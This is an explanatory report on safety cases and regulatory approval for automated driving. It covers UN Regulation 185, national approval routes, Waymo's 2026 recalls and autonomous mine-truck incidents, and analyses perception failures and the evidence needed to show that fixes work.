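AMLAS mainly concerns conventional networks trained on labelled data. Vision-language-action (VLA) models combine camera images with language to produce driving actions, so a passenger can tell the car to overtake or turn around. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes RAISE, a method for building safety cases for such vehicles.

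RAISE adds a list of safe events to the usual hazard analysis, which lists only dangerous ones. It provides two reusable argument structures, one for the claim that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it follows safe ones. Both are necessary because a vehicle that refused every instruction would satisfy the first claim. Yu and colleagues applied the method to SimLingo, a camera-only driving model, in the CARLA simulator and considered nine situations, including junctions, lane changes, overtaking and reversing.

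Yu and colleagues' work is at an early stage. They do not report how often SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions or follows safe ones, and they describe one of its functions only as processing camera information "properly". SMIRK's requirements, by contrast, are specific enough for a reader to find where the system failed to meet them.

The claim about instructions also depends on perception. Whether "reverse" is a safe instruction depends on what is behind the car. A model that interprets the instruction correctly but does not detect a child standing there will accept it, so the safety case still needs a measured miss rate for pedestrians behind the car.

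## How road regulators approve automated driving

Countries differ in who decides whether a developer's safety case is good enough. In the EU and Japan, a government authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, a procedure called type approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the states decide whether a car may drive with nobody at the wheel.

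On 24 June 2026, a UN forum of governments and industry adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Manufacturers will have to produce much the same evidence wherever the rules apply, but the legal force of an approval still differs between countries. The rules leave most judgements about perception to the assessor.

### One set of requirements, two legal effects

The forum voted twice on identical requirements because its members belong to two overlapping treaties. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a vehicle approved in one country under the 1958 treaty can be sold in the other member countries without further checks. The 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for mutual recognition.

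| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
| Position in late 2026 | draft, due to take effect around 30 January 2027 | established on 24 June 2026 |
| Legal effect | countries that apply it accept each other's approvals | each country decides whether to write it into national law |

On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 treaty that they have six months to object to Regulation 185. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. A country can also accept the regulation but decline to apply it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the effective date about a month after the vote, much earlier than the legal notice allows.

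The Global Technical Regulation does not bind manufacturers by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each party should begin a national process to adopt some or all of it, and must notify the forum in writing if it concludes that it cannot. The United States voted in favour, but the law firm Sidley Austin expects that the country "almost certainly will not" copy the text into American law.

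Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. The regulation does not cover haul trucks on a mine's private roads.

### What a manufacturer submits

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the January 2026 draft, and the forum kept the draft's main elements in the rules it adopted. The right-hand column shows what the assessor must judge for each element.

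| Element | What the manufacturer supplies | What the assessor has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | procedures covering development, production and use, with internal and independent audits | whether the company follows them and they work |
| ODD description | geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, light and other traffic | whether the description is complete and the tests match it |
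| Safety case | claims, arguments and evidence that no unreasonable risk remains | how much remaining risk is reasonable |
| Test results | simulation, track and road tests, with reasons to trust each | whether the results are credible or more tests are necessary |
| In-service reporting | a process to monitor vehicles, investigate safety problems and report them | whether an event undermines the original approval |

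Vehicles must also carry a recorder that stores safety-related data in a standard format. The authority can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

In March, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). One reason for this approach is that the strongest evidence does not exist before release. The rules require an automated system to drive at least as safely as a competent human. RAND calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than the American average, and a manufacturer applying for its first approval has driven far fewer. The authority therefore has to accept weaker evidence at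 first and check it against what happens on the road.

That plan depends on good reporting, but the reporting rules still have gaps. In October, Britain pointed out that the definition of a "critical occurrence" is logically inconsistent, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Manufacturers might therefore report the same kind of event differently. That month, the European Commission proposed measurable criteria for each class of event and an explicit procedure for reviewing an approval when reports reveal a problem.

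The Commission also wants manufacturers to track early signs of danger, such as near misses. It tested two candidate measures on SHRP2, an American study of ordinary drivers that recorded 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. High scores are unsurprising because vehicles get close together before most crashes. More seriously, a driverless car that calculates these measures from its own list of detected objects would not count a near miss with a pedestrian it never detected.

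### What the rules require of perception

The draft that Sidley describes requires the system to detect and respond to the objects and events that matter to its driving, but it sets no detection range, permitted miss rate or list of test objects. This wording suits an industry that uses different sensors, though an assessor has to work out what it means for a particular vehicle, for example that a shuttle in a Norwegian forest must detect and respond to moose.

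During the negotiations, the advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". According to the meeting report from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, an annex already lists animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the negotiating group postponed the decision. Developers can't settle which animals a car must respond to by measuring accuracy, because the answer determines which missed detections count as errors.

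The drafting papers contain few numbers. One is a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s², which UNECE lists in an annex table that also covers the fallback to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a minimal risk condition. The threshold does not specify how soon or how often the system must detect a person.

An earlier UN rule, Regulation 157, set a fixed perception requirement. Adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping on motorways, it originally limited the system to 60 km/h and required it to detect vehicles ahead from at least 46 metres. The authority checks on a track that the real range matches the manufacturer's declared range. At 60 km/h, with a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 31 metres to stop, so 46 metres leaves a margin of about 15 metres. On packed snow, with braking at 2 m/s², it needs about 78 metres, so a car that meets the requirement could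 still detect a stationary vehicle too late to stop.

The EU's own regulation, 2022/1426, gives an indicative target of at most one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. Demonstrating that rate directly would take 30 million death-free hours under the zero-failure bound. The regulation initially applied to small series, which for passenger cars meant no more than 1,500 of a type per year. A manufacturer running 1,500 cars for 12 hours a day would need about four and a half years without a death to reach 30 million hours. The target can guide the safety case, as in the earlier derivation of a detector's miss rate, but an authority cannot check it with a test before launch.

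### Simulators, software updates and single networks

A late amendment to the global rules requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools, according to UNECE. This should stop a company from validating a simulator in rain and then using the results for fog without disclosing it. The assessor still has to decide how closely simulated and real detections must agree. A good assessor would ask for results from paired real and simulated encounters, because overall miss rates can be similar even when results differ greatly in individual encounters.

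The governments are also writing guidance for assessors. According to UNECE, the draft covers simulator credibility, safety cases and other parts of the rules, but adds no obligations. It can make assessors more consistent, but a manufacturer can depart from it without necessarily breaking the rules.

A software update can change a vehicle enough that its existing approval no longer covers it. A separate UN rule, Regulation 156, requires manufacturers to run an audited update process and to determine whether each update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, they must have the approval extended before releasing the update. Engineers can usually trace the effects of changing a speed limit in the code, but almost any retraining of a perception network could affect the approval.

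The rules do not require or forbid any technology, including single neural networks that drive from sensor data. In October 2026, Japan asked the drafting group to consider whether such systems need separate requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of its paper, Japan recognised that these systems are flexible and depend less on detailed maps, but warned that engineers may be unable to see how the systems reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident. The last concern matters for approval because a manufacturer that cannot explain a crash will struggle to show that it has removed the cause.

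In a paper, the British government and its approval agency have raised the related possibility that a supplier might obtain approval for a driving system separately from the car. Carmakers could then use one system in several models without repeating the whole assessment. But a lidar that works on a low saloon may have blind spots on a van, and a supplier might withhold information that the carmaker needs. The paper therefore keeps validation in the vehicle as a possible condition of approval.

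### Four routes to the road

**The European Union** combines tests with a review of the manufacturer's evidence. According to a recital on EUR-Lex, automated driving is too complex to assess by performance requirements and tests alone. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists scenarios such as another vehicle cutting in, a stationary obstacle that appears when the vehicle ahead changes lane, and driving in a car park. It also covers simulator credibility and in-service reporting. Guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers the authority's own tests and the ODD. EU law can treat UN regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to its own rules, so Regulation 185 could become a second route to approval.

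**Great Britain** requires a further authorisation after technical approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government must also set principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A named company takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journeys. The government has aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services before then.

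**The United States** has no federal performance standard for automated driving. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, which makes it hard to adopt a rule that depends on an assessor's opinion of a safety case. NHTSA is updating voluntary guidance instead. It opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026, and the guidance may include chapters on safety cases, roadworks and driverless deployment. State rules vary widely. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial deployment, while Texas authorises driverless commercial vehicles largely on the company's own statements. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would replace much of this variation with federal rules.

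**China** published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard covers both systems that need a person ready to take over and systems that don't need one within their ODD. If the person fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition and be capable of changing lanes to do so. According to UNECE, China's representative told the forum that the national standard builds on the global draft but adds more detailed provisions.

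### Moving an approved vehicle to a new place

Approving a robotaxi and permitting its developer to run it in a new city are separate questions, even if the vehicle already works safely in another.

| Move | Does the vehicle's approval carry over? | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg to Munich | yes, if Munich is within the approved ODD | approval of the operating area under German law |
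| Germany to Japan, under Regulation 185 | yes, if both countries apply it | a local permit to drive without a person in charge |
| Germany to London, under Regulation 185 | yes, if both countries apply it | British authorisation and an operator licence, or a pilot permit |
| Phoenix to Austin | yes, the manufacturer's own certification applies nationwide | authorisation from Texas, with no separate permit from the city |
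| Phoenix to Beijing | no | approval under Chinese rules and local permission |

None of these routes automatically requires a new measurement of the detector's miss rate. A local authority may ask for one, and a careful developer would make one anyway, but the developer of the Austin service could lawfully rely mainly on its own judgement.

Mutual recognition under Regulation 185 makes the ODD description very important. In January, Switzerland asked whether a draft paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities would also apply to authorities in countries that receive an approved vehicle. Britain replied that it would apply only to the authority that grants the approval, UNECE reports. For example, a German authority might approve a car for "city streets up to 50 km/h in daylight". Without a geographic limit, that description also covers streets in Osaka. The approval would carry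 over even if the detector had never encountered Japanese road signs or very small vans and the evidence behind the approval did not cover conditions there.

If the operational design domain is limited to named German cities, the German authority must extend it before the car can drive itself in Osaka. This is safer, but assessors in Germany must then judge whether the tests represent Japanese roads, and they may know less about local hazards than the Osaka officials who decide on the permit. Exchanging test data between the two authorities would help, but the Commission's request in October for confidentiality rules on shared in-service reports shows that even this can be difficult.

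After the drafts passed their first vote, OICA, the carmakers' international association, asked for more harmonised rules on using vehicles, as distinct from selling them. Some countries don't fit the approval system. Australia, for example, belongs to the 1958 treaty but issues no type approvals.

A narrower local check could supply much of the missing evidence. The developer could repeat the earlier test with local pedestrians, where 300 independent encounters without a miss would support a miss rate below 1% in the conditions sampled. Testing by day, at night and in rain would take 900 encounters. This is far less work than building a new safety case, and it would expose accuracy losses as large as those researchers found between cities, but not rare failures or unfamiliar local customs.

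### Judging outcomes or fixing the tests

OICA and the suppliers' association, CLEPA, welcomed the safety-case approach because they believe it ensures a high level of safety and leaves room for innovation. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, also supports the rules. In *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), he praises them for not favouring any technology or use and expects them to reduce the confusion caused by separate national approaches.

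Their position has technical support. A fixed test that requires a labelled box around each pedestrian would be difficult to apply to a single network that outputs only a path. Developers can also train a system to pass a known test. If every authority uses the same mannequin in the same jacket, a detector might learn to recognise it but still miss people in robes or wheelchairs. A safety case can address each system's particular weaknesses if someone looks for them.

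The main argument for fixed tests is that two assessors should not reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Under mutual recognition, a lenient decision in one country can allow vehicles to be sold in dozens of others, and manufacturers may choose where to apply. Support comes mostly from existing law: the American requirement for objective standards, Regulation 157's detection range and China's more detailed provisions. Britain's review of Regulation 185 strengthens the argument, because it found requirements with no method of assessment, as well as assessment provisions that matched no requirement.

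Measuring ODD coverage is a possible compromise, though a limited one. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* claims that Regulation 185 obliges manufacturers to prove coverage with stated metrics and targets, and that miles driven do not count as evidence. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has a commercial interest in this reading. Even if this reading is right, the value of a coverage result depends on the metric, since in the earlier mine example four tests could "cover" every level of ten attributes.

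Fixed perception tests would work best as a minimum requirement for every system, in addition to its safety case. Failing to detect a pedestrian at the required distance would be a clear reason to refuse approval, but passing the tests would not be enough to grant it. The authority could vary the mannequins and clothing without warning the developer, and repeat part of the test in each new country. If a system uses a single network that doesn't output a list of objects, the authority could instead measure when the car starts to slow down, although this would test perception and planning together.

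No such test is likely to enter the global rules soon. The drafting group was due to begin its next phase in The Hague in December 2026. It expects intermediate proposals by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

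## When released systems fail: recalls and operating restrictions in 2026

Some failures appear only after a vehicle enters service, regardless of what its developer and the authorities checked beforehand. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed at least five recalls after its cars drove into closed freeway lanes and flood water, passed stopped school buses and mishandled a police officer's hand signals. Failures on freeways and at school buses continued after the company installed a fix.

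### From report to return

A robotaxi recall rarely involves a garage. Waymo owns all the affected cars and changes their software or operating limits itself. A correction typically has five steps:

1. **Report.** The company learns of a failure from its own monitoring, a passenger, the police, a school district or a video on the news.
2. **Interim limit.** It narrows the operational design domain (ODD), for example by taking the cars off freeways.
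3. **Software change.** Engineers look for the cause and change the perception network, the planner or the map.
4. **Retest.** They run the new version on recordings of the failure, in simulation and on the road with a person behind the wheel.
5. **Return.** The company lifts the limit, ideally for a few cars at first.

The formal recall can come at any point in this cycle. Waymo filed the school-bus recall three weeks after updating the last car, but filed the latest freeway recall before it had a software fix. NHTSA does not have to approve a fix before the cars return. If failures continue, it can open a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can also restrict where driverless cars operate in the state.

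### Three rounds on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. It restricted freeway driving three times in the following year.

| 2026 | What the cars did | Interim limit | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | six passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones in Phoenix | restrictions on freeway driving | operational measures to improve awareness of closures and the response to them |
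| May | seven drove between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area | restrictions on freeway driving from 19 May | new software from 16 June, return from 25 June |
| October–November | eleven incidents in closed lanes | no driverless freeway rides from 11 November | still in development on 30 November |

After the incident involving the seven cars on 18 May, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, all those that could drive on freeways without a driver. In its amended filing of 2 July, Waymo told NHTSA that the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone.

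With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², slowing from 100 to 50 km/h cuts the stopping distance from about 78 metres to 23, but the car slows only if it recognises the zone.

Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June. The filing does not specify whether the first cars to return already had the new software.

According to Rivers, Waymo's November recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California acted on two events. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're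 Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that during a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, often so that crews can clear debris or a crash.

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department called the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". It added that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo took corrective action.

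Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in every market on the same day, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). It kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel and continued its service on city streets. On 19 November it filed the recall of all 4,488 vehicles, covering its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Eleven days later, the only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways.

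### Whether the cars failed to recognise the closures

The April events come closest to a confirmed perception failure, because Waymo wrote that its cars "did not recognize" the ramp-closure signs. Mapping also failed as a safeguard. The construction zones had been planned in advance, so an up-to-date map could have kept the cars away even if no camera had read a sign.

Waymo attributed the May events to wrongly prioritising other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first would be a planning failure: a car might detect the closure but enter it anyway to avoid a merging truck. The second would be a perception failure. Waymo did not say how many of the seven cars failed in each way.

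Recognising a zone also takes more than detecting cones. A detector could draw an accurate box around every cone, and the system could still fail to conclude that the lane behind them was closed. The detector would have a high average precision (AP) for cones, and retraining it on more pictures of cones would not fix the problem.

The car in the traffic break probably detected the patrol vehicles, since it tried to drive around them. It likely made the mistake of treating them as ordinary slow vehicles, which a car would normally overtake. During a traffic break, drivers have to stay behind the patrol vehicles. This resembles a concept shift, in which the same input calls for a different response. It isn't publicly known whether the software had identified the vehicles as police. Waymo also hasn't explained publicly why three cars entered the closure the day before. In its announcement of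 the recall, as reported by The Straits Times, the company mentioned only "unusual circumstances".

### How much the absence of injuries proves

Waymo points out that the November encounters on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries, and it reported none from the eleven closed-lane events. This evidence is relevant because a car that wrongly enters a closed lane may still detect and avoid the workers and machines in it. Waymo's overall crash record on city streets is also good.

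Eleven events are too few to show that such incursions are harmless. Even if the events were independent, the absence of collisions would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as 24% per incursion. They were not fully independent, because three of the cars entered the same closure. The outcome of an incursion also depends on where the workers are. A crew behind cones may step into the lane without checking for traffic, because the cones are supposed to keep traffic out.

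The DMV based its order on the danger to those workers, while Waymo's statement describes what happened to them. Both can be right.

### Flood water that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car without passengers came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the water swept the car away. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

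The car detected the water, so the known failure is in its driving policy. On faster roads, the software could slow down instead of stopping for a flood that might be impassable. Perception errors may also have contributed. Cameras and lidar mostly record the surface of muddy water, and the filing does not include the car's estimate of the depth. If that estimate was far too low, a stricter stopping rule based on it might also fail.

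Waymo narrowed the ODD the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This kind of limit does not require the car to judge the depth of water, but it does depend on predicting where flooding will occur. In May, Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports. Those cars may have been on slower streets, which the April limit did not cover, or the forecasts may have been wrong. NHTSA accepted the limit only as an interim remedy and required Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

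### School buses that the cars had stopped for

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for such buses set off again too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's unusually clear explanation:

1. The software already had a rule to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles.
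2. A release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do.
3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the bus's way.
4. It then drove on to clear the way, passing the bus while its lights or stop arm were still active.

This was a failure of prediction and planning, since the car had recognised the bus well enough to yield to it. The rule about blocking buses had not caused this problem until engineers changed a different part of the software. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. When it announced the recall in December, it considered its fixes sufficient and declined a Texas request to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

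By then the school district in Austin had reported 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about software updates. This is weaker evidence against the fix than it appears, because Waymo did not finish updating its cars until 17 November.

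NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. A remote assistant in Michigan, prompted by the car to say whether this was a school bus with active signals, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

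The immediate cause was a person's wrong answer, which the November software fix was not designed to prevent. But the car needed a person's input, so its perception system may not have identified the signals with confidence. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

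Neither statement is enough to establish whether the fix worked. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete. If NHTSA's count ran until March, it would also cover about four months after the fix, and about two-thirds of the incidents would fall in that later period if the rate had not changed. If the fix had halved the rate, the incidents would split evenly between the two periods. A majority of incidents after the fix is therefore compatible with either a large improvement or none, depending on the size of the majority. NHTSA treats the total as confidential, as the blog Bot Mutiny notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

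NHTSA's investigation is also broader than the recalled defect. Under the agency's definitions, its December 2025 questions to Waymo covered any car that passed a bus with its stop arm extended, whatever the cause. The absence of citations since March is encouraging but does not mean that no car has passed a bus. A citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation, and most schools close for the summer.

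### The officer hidden from view

Waymo's other November recall concerns intersections where people direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less reliable source than the filings, describes the crash that led to it. On 8 May, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the intersection looked clear. The car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

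The car stopped for the signal, so it must have recognised it, but it is still unclear whether tracking or planning failed afterwards. Waymo began installing the correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November, almost six months after the crash.

### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. Four of the cars had crashed after entering areas where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility, and one of these crashes killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. This stage can end with a recall request or without action, and the upgrade was not a finding of a defect. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* mentions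 a separate investigation of Tesla's driverless Cybercab.

This case concerns perception more directly than the others here, because the system relies on cameras and all three conditions reduce what a camera can record. The network may miss a person or vehicle in the glare, or the software may fail to detect that its cameras have become unreliable and so not warn the driver in time. NHTSA is examining the second possibility in particular. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in one second, so a warning one second before a crash is too late for a driver who is not already watching the road.

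Unlike crashes of driverless cars, these crashes also involve a failure by the human driver. An attentive driver might have braked in some of them, and the published summaries do not establish how much the software was to blame. An open investigation does not by itself restrict where owners may use the system, whereas California's order took effect immediately.

### Evidence that a fix works

Waymo wrote that it released the school-bus fix after "successful validation", but did not state how many tests it ran or what result counted as a pass. Its July filing on construction zones describes the new software but includes no test results. The company may have strong unpublished evidence, but outsiders could judge these fixes only by what happened afterwards.

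A fix is easiest to test on the recorded failure. Engineers can replay the seven incursions of 18 May and check that the new software stays out of the closed lanes. The software has to pass this test, but the test is weak because the engineers had those recordings when they designed the change. The failures in April involved ramp signs, those in May involved cones, and one in November involved moving police cars. For a better test, engineers would hold back the recordings from some sites until the software was finished, then vary the cones, signs, lighting and surrounding traffic.

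Engineers also have to test functions they did not mean to change. The school-bus failures began after an update to how the software predicts what other road users will do, so testing only whether those predictions had improved might have missed the problem.

On the road, the right measure is the share of lane closures approached that cars enter. Suppose the old software entered one closed lane in every 500 it approached. To show with 95% confidence that the new version does better, the company would need about 1,500 independent approaches without an entry. Showing a tenfold improvement would take about 15,000 such approaches. A hundred cars passing the same cones on one night would provide much less evidence than a hundred approaches to different closures.

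The eleven incidents after the June software fix were enough for regulators and Waymo to take the cars off the freeway again, but they do not prove that the fix had no effect. Waymo's filings do not give the number of closures its cars passed, so readers cannot calculate whether the failure rate fell. Waymo also extended its freeway service to Miami in May and Austin in September, which probably exposed the cars to more closures.

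Before California lifts its restriction, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The DMV's public statement does not specify how many closures the cars must pass or what failure rate is allowed. A staged return could supply both figures. Specialist drivers would first take the cars past many unfamiliar closures, and then a small driverless group would operate when few crews are working. If Waymo published how many closures its cars passed and how many they entered at each stage, the DMV could stop the expansion before a repeat of the incident in which seven cars drove through the same cones.

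## How a mine decides that a driverless machine may run

A mine operator can control who enters its site, which a robotaxi company cannot do on public streets. The operator can close a road, fence off a pit, refuse entry to anyone without a permit and put a transmitter on every vehicle that enters. These controls remove much of the risk before a truck's perception system has to detect anyone. They also leave the operator with most of the responsibility for deciding whether the truck may run. In New South Wales, for example, the law places the primary duty of care on the business that runs the mine, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020).

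### How site controls lower the demand on perception

Driverless trucks work in an autonomous operating zone, an area where the operator has authorised machines to drive themselves. People and staffed vehicles need permission to enter it. Each vehicle transmits its position, and the control system uses this to keep trucks out of a "safety bubble" around the vehicle. Control-room staff can stop the trucks remotely.

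Lower speed limits also reduce the detection range a machine needs. The loaded haul truck in the earlier example needs 62 metres at 50 km/h but only 26 metres at 30 km/h.

The table continues the example of a mine that tolerates one collision with a person on foot per 10 million truck-hours, or 0.1 per million. The numbers are illustrative.

| Controls in place | Encounters that only the detector can resolve, per million truck-hours | Highest tolerable miss rate |
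|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.001% |
| Fences, gates and permits prevent 99% of encounters | 100 | 0.1% |
| Radio tags or the person's own reaction resolve 90% of the rest | 10 | 1% |

The site controls make the requirement on the detector 1,000 times less strict. That makes the requirement practical to test, because the number of miss-free encounters needed under the zero-failure bound falls from 300,000 to 300.

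A 1% miss rate is acceptable only because so few people depend on the detector. If someone without a tag walks into a truck's path, the fence and the tag have already failed. Unless she steps aside or somebody else stops the truck, her chance of being hit is the detector's miss rate in the conditions at that moment, which could be far above 1% on a dusty night.

Access control and tags can also fail together, because someone who walks in through a broken fence probably has no tag. Suppose the broken fence adds 50 encounters per million truck-hours, all with untagged people who do not step clear. Total encounters rise from 100 to 150, but those that only the detector can resolve rise from 10 to 60. The tolerable miss rate therefore falls from 1% to 0.17%.

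Staff authorised to be at the mine can bypass access control too. In WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214*, supervisors in a light vehicle saw an empty haul truck leave a controlled area, assumed it was safe to enter and went in without following the entry procedure. A loaded truck travelling at about 20 km/h hit them as they left. The report does not describe the truck as driverless, but the same shortcut would bypass the access control around a driverless truck.

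### Collisions and near misses

WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-shift collision at an open-pit mine. The control room directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop to position itself under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and the loop were in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground or put up signs.

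A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a system for monitoring the truck's path but was not fully aware of where the truck would go. The driver recognised the danger and tried to avoid the truck, but it was too late. The collision caused minor injuries to the driver and significant damage to the truck.

The truck detected the water cart in its path, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. With the same delay and braking as in the earlier example, a truck needs 42 metres to stop from that speed. Earlier detection might have helped if the cart was visible from further away. The detection may have come from the truck's sensors or from the cart's transmitted position, so the collision is not clear evidence for or against learned perception. WorkSafe WA identified inadequate change management as a contributory cause. The mine had released a new route in the software without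 telling the people who drove across it.

Communication played a larger part in the near miss described in WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*. It developed as follows:

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two driverless trucks stopped.
2. Staff believed that the trucks had lost contact with the network and could not restart by themselves. They sent two operators to recover them manually.
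3. In fact, the trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the control system was holding the trucks away from those vehicles.
4. Staff deactivated the affected vehicles in the control system. When they deactivated the last one, its safety bubble disappeared.
5. The trucks sounded their horns twice and drove forward while the operators were trying to board.

One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

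The trucks correctly stopped when they lost coverage. The danger came when they restarted, which the operators did not expect because they had misunderstood the trucks' mode and had not noticed the indicator lights that showed it. WorkSafe WA also lists the trucks' failure to detect a person about to board as a contributory cause. Once the safety bubble was gone, a sensor covering the space beside the truck could have been the last protection, but a forward-facing detector would have been little use to someone on the ladder.

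In other collisions, better detection might have made no difference. In March 2019, two of BHP's driverless trucks lost traction and collided at the Jimblebar iron-ore mine in Western Australia. One was travelling empty at about 14 km/h and the other loaded at 27 km/h. Nobody was hurt, and BHP blamed heavy rain. If mud halved the earlier truck's braking to 1 m/s², it would need 36 metres instead of 22 to stop from 27 km/h, even if it detected the other truck immediately.

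A month earlier, a driverless truck had backed into another at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine. Fortescue, which had the most to lose from a system failure, insisted that its haulage system had not failed, according to Mining Magazine's *Autonomous truck collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek*. The state regulator, quoted by Fully Loaded, stressed that control-room operators must be competent and that it is "critical that local conditions are verified".

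After a collision, a mine can strengthen its site controls instead of the detector. In May 2019, a semi-autonomous bulldozer hit a staffed excavator at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales and trapped its driver, who was not injured. Mining Monthly's *Wilpinjong introduces measures after semi-autonomous equipment collision* reports on the regulator's investigation. The mine put a proximity and automatic-stop system on all machinery and kept machines further apart. It also gave staff working in the area portable units, which protect people on foot only while they are carrying them.

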